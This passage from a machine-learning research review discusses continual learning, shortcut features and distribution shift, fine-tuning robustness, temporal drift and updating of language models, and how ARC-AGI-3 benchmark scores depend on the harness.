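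The physics result suggests that the first task did no harm, since a separate run from the base model scored 19.7 per cent at best. The failure after mathematics is much more serious, but its cause is unclear. The mathematics models started from a different, fine-tuned base, which seemed to follow instructions less well. That base can't be the whole explanation, because Tiwari and colleagues trained another mathematics model from it that learned the second task almost as well as a model with no earlier task. That model had used fast-slow training, which alternates updates to the weights with improvements to the prompt, so its weights needed to change less. One untested possibility is that the failed model stopped writing its queries in the required format, so every attempt scored zero and training had nothing to reinforce.

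In another experiment, the team trained one model on HoVer, then on predicting the output of computer code, then on physics, for 200 steps each. Ordinary reinforcement learning stalled on the code task and ended at 20.4 per cent, whereas fast-slow training reached 40.6 per cent. Neither mixing in examples from earlier tasks nor adding a KL penalty helped. Optimising the prompt once, at the start of the code task, raised the result to 34.2 per cent. Much of that gain may come directly from the better prompt, which on its own raised the untrained base model's score from 22.8 to 30.2 per cent.

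The stall also occurred when physics came first and HoVer last. But the code task was second in both orders, and it may be slow to learn. Starting from the base model, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 39.7 per cent on it after 500 steps, more than twice the length of the stage. Comparing the stalled run with a base model trained on the code task for 200 steps would show how much the earlier task contributed to the stall.

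*Reasoning Portability* (2026) gives a more direct account of lost exploration. Models that learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning sometimes lost all ability to learn when the KL penalty was weak or absent, because the gradients became too small to move the policy. Pass@k on the first task also rose only slightly with k, so extra attempts produced few new answers. These results support the idea that lost diversity hampers later learning, but they conflict with evidence that a KL penalty failed to rescue the code task in one experiment and reduced new learning in another.

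Other models have kept learning through a series of tasks. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six short puzzles, such as counting letters and rotating a matrix, for 100 steps each. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the model's performance on all six, but on the last it levelled off at 80 per cent, while fast-slow training reached 99.9 per cent.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models that take in images and instructions also learned well when reinforcement learning moved them from one task to the next, even though training adjusted only a small set of added weights. The paper's explanation is that a reward for success or failure carries very little information per attempt, so small changes to the weights are enough. But an agent whose attempts all fail would get no useful information from the reward, however easily its weights could change.

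## Tests of trained models on data unlike their training data

Most robustness tests freeze a model's weights and score the model on data from a different source than its training data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting-recognition competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Entrants received training digits written by census workers, but the official test digits were written by high-school students. Systems with less than 1 per cent error on held-out census digits did substantially worse on the students' digits.

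This result shows that the systems transferred poorly to the students' handwriting. Nobody trained them on it, so the result doesn't show that they were unable to learn it. A test can reveal trouble with learning only if the model has something to learn from, such as further training or feedback in its input.

### Shortcuts that stop working

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on images where cows are mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, which then labels any animal on grass a cow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of relying on shortcuts.

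Suppose the background matches the label in 95 per cent of the training photographs, the animal's shape matches it in 85 per cent, and their errors are independent. After the shift, the background matches in only 50 per cent, while shape still matches in 85 per cent. The losses below are for classifiers that give the best possible probabilities on the training data. Giving each label a probability of one half results in a loss of 0.69.

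| Features used | Training accuracy | Training loss | Accuracy after shift | Loss after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 0.20 | 50% | 1.52 |
| Shape | 85% | 0.42 | 85% | 0.42 |
| Both | 95% | 0.14 | 50% | 1.00 |

When shape and background disagree in the training data, the background is right 77 per cent of the time, so a classifier that uses both always predicts the label that the background indicates. Shape affects only its confidence. Ignoring the background would lower training accuracy by 10 points, so training penalises the classifier that transfers best. This harms transfer but not the ability to learn, because a linear classifier could recover after the shift by shrinking the weight on the background.

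More data of the same kind would not help, but data from several sources might. If the background agrees with the label in 95 per cent of photographs from one region and 75 per cent from another, while shape agrees in 85 per cent from each, both features average 85 per cent. Pooling the regions makes the two features look equally reliable, but comparing the regions shows that only shape is stable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a training method that uses such differences to find stable features. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested it on text classification and varied how much the strength of a shortcut differed between two training sources. When the sources were statistically identical, IRM had no differences to use and became the same as ordinary training. Its accuracy after the shift tended to rise as the difference grew. Varied data help here because they contain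 information that uniform data lack, which is separate from any effect on how easily the weights can change.

Networks also use shortcuts they don't need. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers that fail this way even on easy tasks. They traced the failures to geometric and statistical skews that shortcuts introduce into the data.

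Gradient descent can contribute to this brittleness. Suppose a reliable feature always has the right sign but a size of 0.2, while a shortcut has a size of 1 and the right sign in 95 per cent of cases. After one step of logistic regression, starting from zero weights with a learning rate of 1, the shortcut contributes 0.45 to the classifier's score and the reliable feature 0.02. The reliable feature takes roughly 600 steps to outweigh the shortcut. Until then, accuracy is 95 per cent in training and 50 per cent if the shortcut becomes random. Afterwards it is 100 per cent in both cases. The brittleness in this example is a side effect of the optimiser, and longer training on the same stable data removes it.

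### Solutions that validation cannot tell apart

In other cases, several solutions fit the training data equally well. Suppose the shape of the animal's ears always agrees with the shape of its body in the training photographs, but is unrelated to the label after the shift. A classifier will score 85 per cent on training and held-out data whether it uses the body, the ears or a mixture. After the shift, a classifier that uses the body still scores 85 per cent, but one that uses the ears scores 50 per cent.

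*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem, called underspecification, in which training can produce solutions that have equal validation scores but perform differently on shifted data. Which solution a network finds may depend on its random starting weights or the order of the examples. The robust solution has no disadvantage in training, so this fits the neglect reading. Validation scores can't be used to pick out the robust solution, but testing several separately trained copies of the network on shifted data can help.

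### Accuracy before and after a shift

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that accuracy on familiar and shifted data rose together across a wide range of models. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for the satellite images and wildlife photographs in two datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in real use. If shortcuts dominated in practice, the models that fit their training distribution best should often have done worst on the shifted data. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue images.

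The relation held across network designs, training-set sizes and lengths of training. So when longer training improved accuracy on familiar data, it generally improved accuracy on shifted data too. This counts against the idea that long training on stable data usually makes a frozen model brittle. A year earlier, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as methods designed for shifted data.

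Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later found exceptions, showing in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that on some real datasets, higher accuracy under shift requires giving up accuracy on familiar data. On such datasets, a study that keeps only the models with the best accuracy on familiar data will miss the most robust ones. Selecting language models by validation loss has the same weakness.

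Wrong labels can also reverse the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained classifiers on coloured handwritten digits, where colour was a shortcut, and added varying amounts of label noise. With little noise, the two accuracies rose together, but with a lot of noise, models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. When training stopped before the network had memorised the noisy labels, the correlation stayed positive. The harm from longer training here also depends on errors in the labels.

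A positive correlation can also hide a group of examples for which it does not hold. Suppose one model is 80 per cent accurate on familiar data and another is 90 per cent accurate. On nine tenths of the shifted data they score 70 and 80 per cent, but on the remaining tenth they score 60 and 40. Overall, the second model still looks more robust, with 76 per cent against 69. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* presents a method for finding such groups. MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes how Olawale Salaudeen trained thousands of models and looked for shifted examples that the most accurate ones tended to get wrong. The researchers set aside examples that were simply hard to classify. A search this wide could find some groups by chance, so it matters that the examples in each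 group share something recognisable.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks lack the harmful changes in shortcuts they are meant to test. Ordinary training does well on such benchmarks because the shortcuts keep working. Salaudeen worked on this paper too, so the two criticisms are not independent. If the criticisms are right, the earlier results still hold for the shifts researchers measured but are weak evidence about a shift that breaks a shortcut.

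Shortcuts also undermine a way of estimating accuracy without labels. Earlier work had found that when models' accuracy on shifted data, plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, follows a straight line, the rate at which two models agree follows the same line. A developer can then estimate accuracy on shifted data by counting how often models agree. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that this works well without shortcuts, but that shortcuts make both relations curved and agreement higher than accuracy, presumably because models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes. The estimate would then be too high.

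### Letting an image or sound classifier adapt

A linear probe is a simple way to adapt a frozen network to new data. It trains a new output layer and leaves all other weights unchanged. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate, weight decay and optimiser, then trained linear probes on image classes the networks had never seen. All the networks correctly classified more than 99 per cent of their training images and between 88 and 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images. Their test scores were only weakly related to how well the probes did. The narrow range of test scores makes a strong relation harder to detect, but developers choosing among finished networks face the same narrow range.

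Fine-tuning all of a network's weights gives it more freedom to adapt but can make it less robust. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the final layer, on ten kinds of shift. On average, full fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate than linear probing on data like the fine-tuning set, but 7 points less accurate on shifted data.

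A network with three weights shows why. Its prediction is

v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

and the right answer is always x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has produced good features, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, but the new output weight v starts at zero. In the fine-tuning data x₁ is always 1 and x₂ always 0, so the target is 1.

- A linear probe changes only v, which rises to 1. The network is then right for every input.
- Full fine-tuning with small steps changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The weight b₂ gets no gradient, because x₂ is zero, and stays at 1.
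- If a shifted input has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the fine-tuned network predicts 0.79 instead of 1.

Fine-tuning has changed the features for familiar inputs to compensate for a poor output weight, so they no longer match the features for other inputs. To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues train the output layer first and then all the weights. In this example, the first stage removes the whole error, so the features never change. With real networks, the two-stage method did better than either alternative on both kinds of data. The damage therefore comes largely from how fine-tuning begins, not from any rigidity left by pretraining.

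Models can also pick up new shortcuts as they adapt. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested classifiers that learn to recognise a type of sound from one or five examples. Accuracy fell when the background noise in a test recording did not match that of its own class, and fell further when it matched that of another class, which shows that the classifiers had partly learned to recognise the background.

Training on cases where the usual cue fails reduces the problem but can lower accuracy on ordinary images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that take in images and text, and varied the share of training examples with misleading cues. With a larger share, both models did better on types of misleading cue they had not trained on, but worse on ordinary images. We would expect the worse results on ordinary images from the worked example with cows and camels, because ignoring the background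 lowers accuracy wherever it is still a useful cue.

### Text from later years

Language models normally face a shift as soon as people use them, because their training text is older than the questions they receive. To measure its effect, Thomas and colleagues trained separate models with 411 million weights on web text from single years and tested each on every other year. They did this with three text collections, which together span 2013 to 2025. Since some years' text is harder to predict, they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

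ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where s is the training year and t the test year. If a model trained on 2015 has a loss of 3.3 on text from 2020, and a model trained on 2020 has a loss of 3.2, the excess loss is 0.1.

In all three collections, the excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. It was larger for older models tested on newer text than for newer models tested on older text. Some of the change in the text came from how it was gathered rather than from changes in the world. For example, all three collections draw on the Common Crawl archive, which expanded its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites in each collection at least doubled that year.

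Training on many years of shuffled text mixes old text with new. Thomas and colleagues compared training on everything up to a given date with training on only the five years before it. Training on the recent text usually gave a lower loss on the next year's general web text and biomedical papers, but had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. Choosing how many years of text to use resembles choosing a window length for a bandit policy, where the best length depends on how fast the problem changes.

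If a deployed model's weights are frozen, any decline in its performance must come from the data or from how people use it. Raw scores over time are therefore hard to interpret. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated questions. Both did worse on recent papers when predicting scientific citations, but better on recent articles in a news test. The questions may have changed in difficulty as well as in distance from the training data.

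A drop in scores is better evidence of decline when the model's training cutoff is known. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Dai and colleagues that tested language models on questions generated from each day's news. The models' accuracy fell between 2020 and 2024, and it fell faster after their training data ended, even when they could consult retrieved documents. This shows a decline in performance on new material, but not whether further training would restore it.

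### Updating a language model as the web changes

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested repeated updating at a realistic scale. They trained models with 3 billion weights on web text from May 2013, then on 113 further monthly collections in order, up to July 2024. For comparison, they trained separate models from scratch on all the text available at cutoff dates about two years apart.

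The table shows loss relative to a model trained from scratch on all the months together, for the longer of the two training budgets. Lower is better. "Later months" means text from months after a model's latest update.

| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New text with elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
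| Half new text, half old, with falling peak learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training on new text alone gave the best results on the current month but caused the most forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation, which made a second language harder to learn in an earlier experiment, again reduced forgetting but also limited new learning. Mixing in old text almost eliminated the forgetting, and repeated retraining took 2.6 times as much computation as the whole series of updates.

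These models did not collapse as image classifiers did after thousands of abrupt tasks, possibly because web text changes little from one month to the next and the best peak learning rate for the monthly updates was only a thirtieth of the initial one. The averages could also hide a gradual decline over the 113 updates. The updated models in the table had trained on twice as many tokens as the reference model, so their good results on the current month don't prove that they learned as easily as a fresh network. With equal numbers of tokens, training on new text only gave a result 0.027 worse than the reference model's on the current month.

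In a comparison that resembles warm starting, a model trained first on May 2013 and then on all the other months at once averaged 49.9 on 22 general tasks, while a model trained from scratch on all the months averaged 50.6. The gap is 0.7 points, and repeated runs of another method varied by about 0.3. The long first phase may have left a small lasting disadvantage, but the model trained in two phases had also seen a less varied mixture of text, which could also explain the gap.

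Replaying old text improved predictions of answers about mathematics and of the documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library, but made predictions worse for PyTorch, a newer library, and for programming questions on Stack Overflow. Retaining old information thus helps when it is still accurate, as it did for the learner that returned weight to experts that had done well before.

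Öncel and colleagues took six released models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights, and updated them using web text from after each model's training data ended. They then asked the models questions about news from before and after that date. Five of the six improved on questions about the later news, and average scores on 13 general tests stayed within one point of the original models' scores.

Models with fewer pretraining tokens per weight tended to gain more, which fits the evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. The rank correlation was −0.63, but with only six models, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in five. Öncel and colleagues point out that the models also differed in design and training data.

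It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from new knowledge. The model that gained most, OLMo2-7B, improved by 12.2 points on true-or-false questions about later events but by 16.7 points on those about earlier ones. It may have made both gains by getting better at answering true-or-false questions, but Öncel and colleagues attribute much of the improvement on earlier events to web pages that reappear in later collections. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 5.8 points for later events and 2.0 for earlier ones, which is better evidence that the model learned something new.

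The small changes in average scores hide a lot of forgetting. Across 191 combinations of models and settings, the models lost about six correct answers for every ten they gained. Higher learning rates increased both gains and losses, and moderate rates gave the best balance.

### Games with unknown rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, requires players to learn during the test. It is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. The foundation keeps some hidden so that developers can't train a model to memorise them.

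When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) still reported both scores in late October. A system built by outside researchers scored 100 per cent in July, but only on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

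With the standard harness, Astra carried only its own notes from one move to the next. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6's score without any change to its weights. A low score on such a test can therefore come from poor memory between moves rather than from an inability to learn. Some comparisons are also misleading because they mix harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness.

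With OpenAI's memory features and the highest reasoning effort, Astra also learned from little experience. On 96 per cent of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warned that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That objection applies less to the 62.7 per cent score, because the standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface.

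A model with fixed weights can therefore work out the rules of a game it has not seen and use them efficiently. This is strong evidence against the claim that training must leave a network unable to adapt in context. It doesn't show how stable training data affects adaptation, because OpenAI has not disclosed what Astra was trained on. The test games were hidden, so Astra could not have memorised them, but it may have been trained on similar ones. If its training included thousands of small games with unknown rules, its success would be an example of meta-learning on a stable family of tasks. The same score would show much broader transfer if the training included nothing of the kind.

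The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent doesn't settle this either, because the scores come from different models, whose size, data and training may all differ. ARC Prize adds that its games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. Because Astra's weights stay fixed during a game, its scores don't measure how well it would learn from further training.
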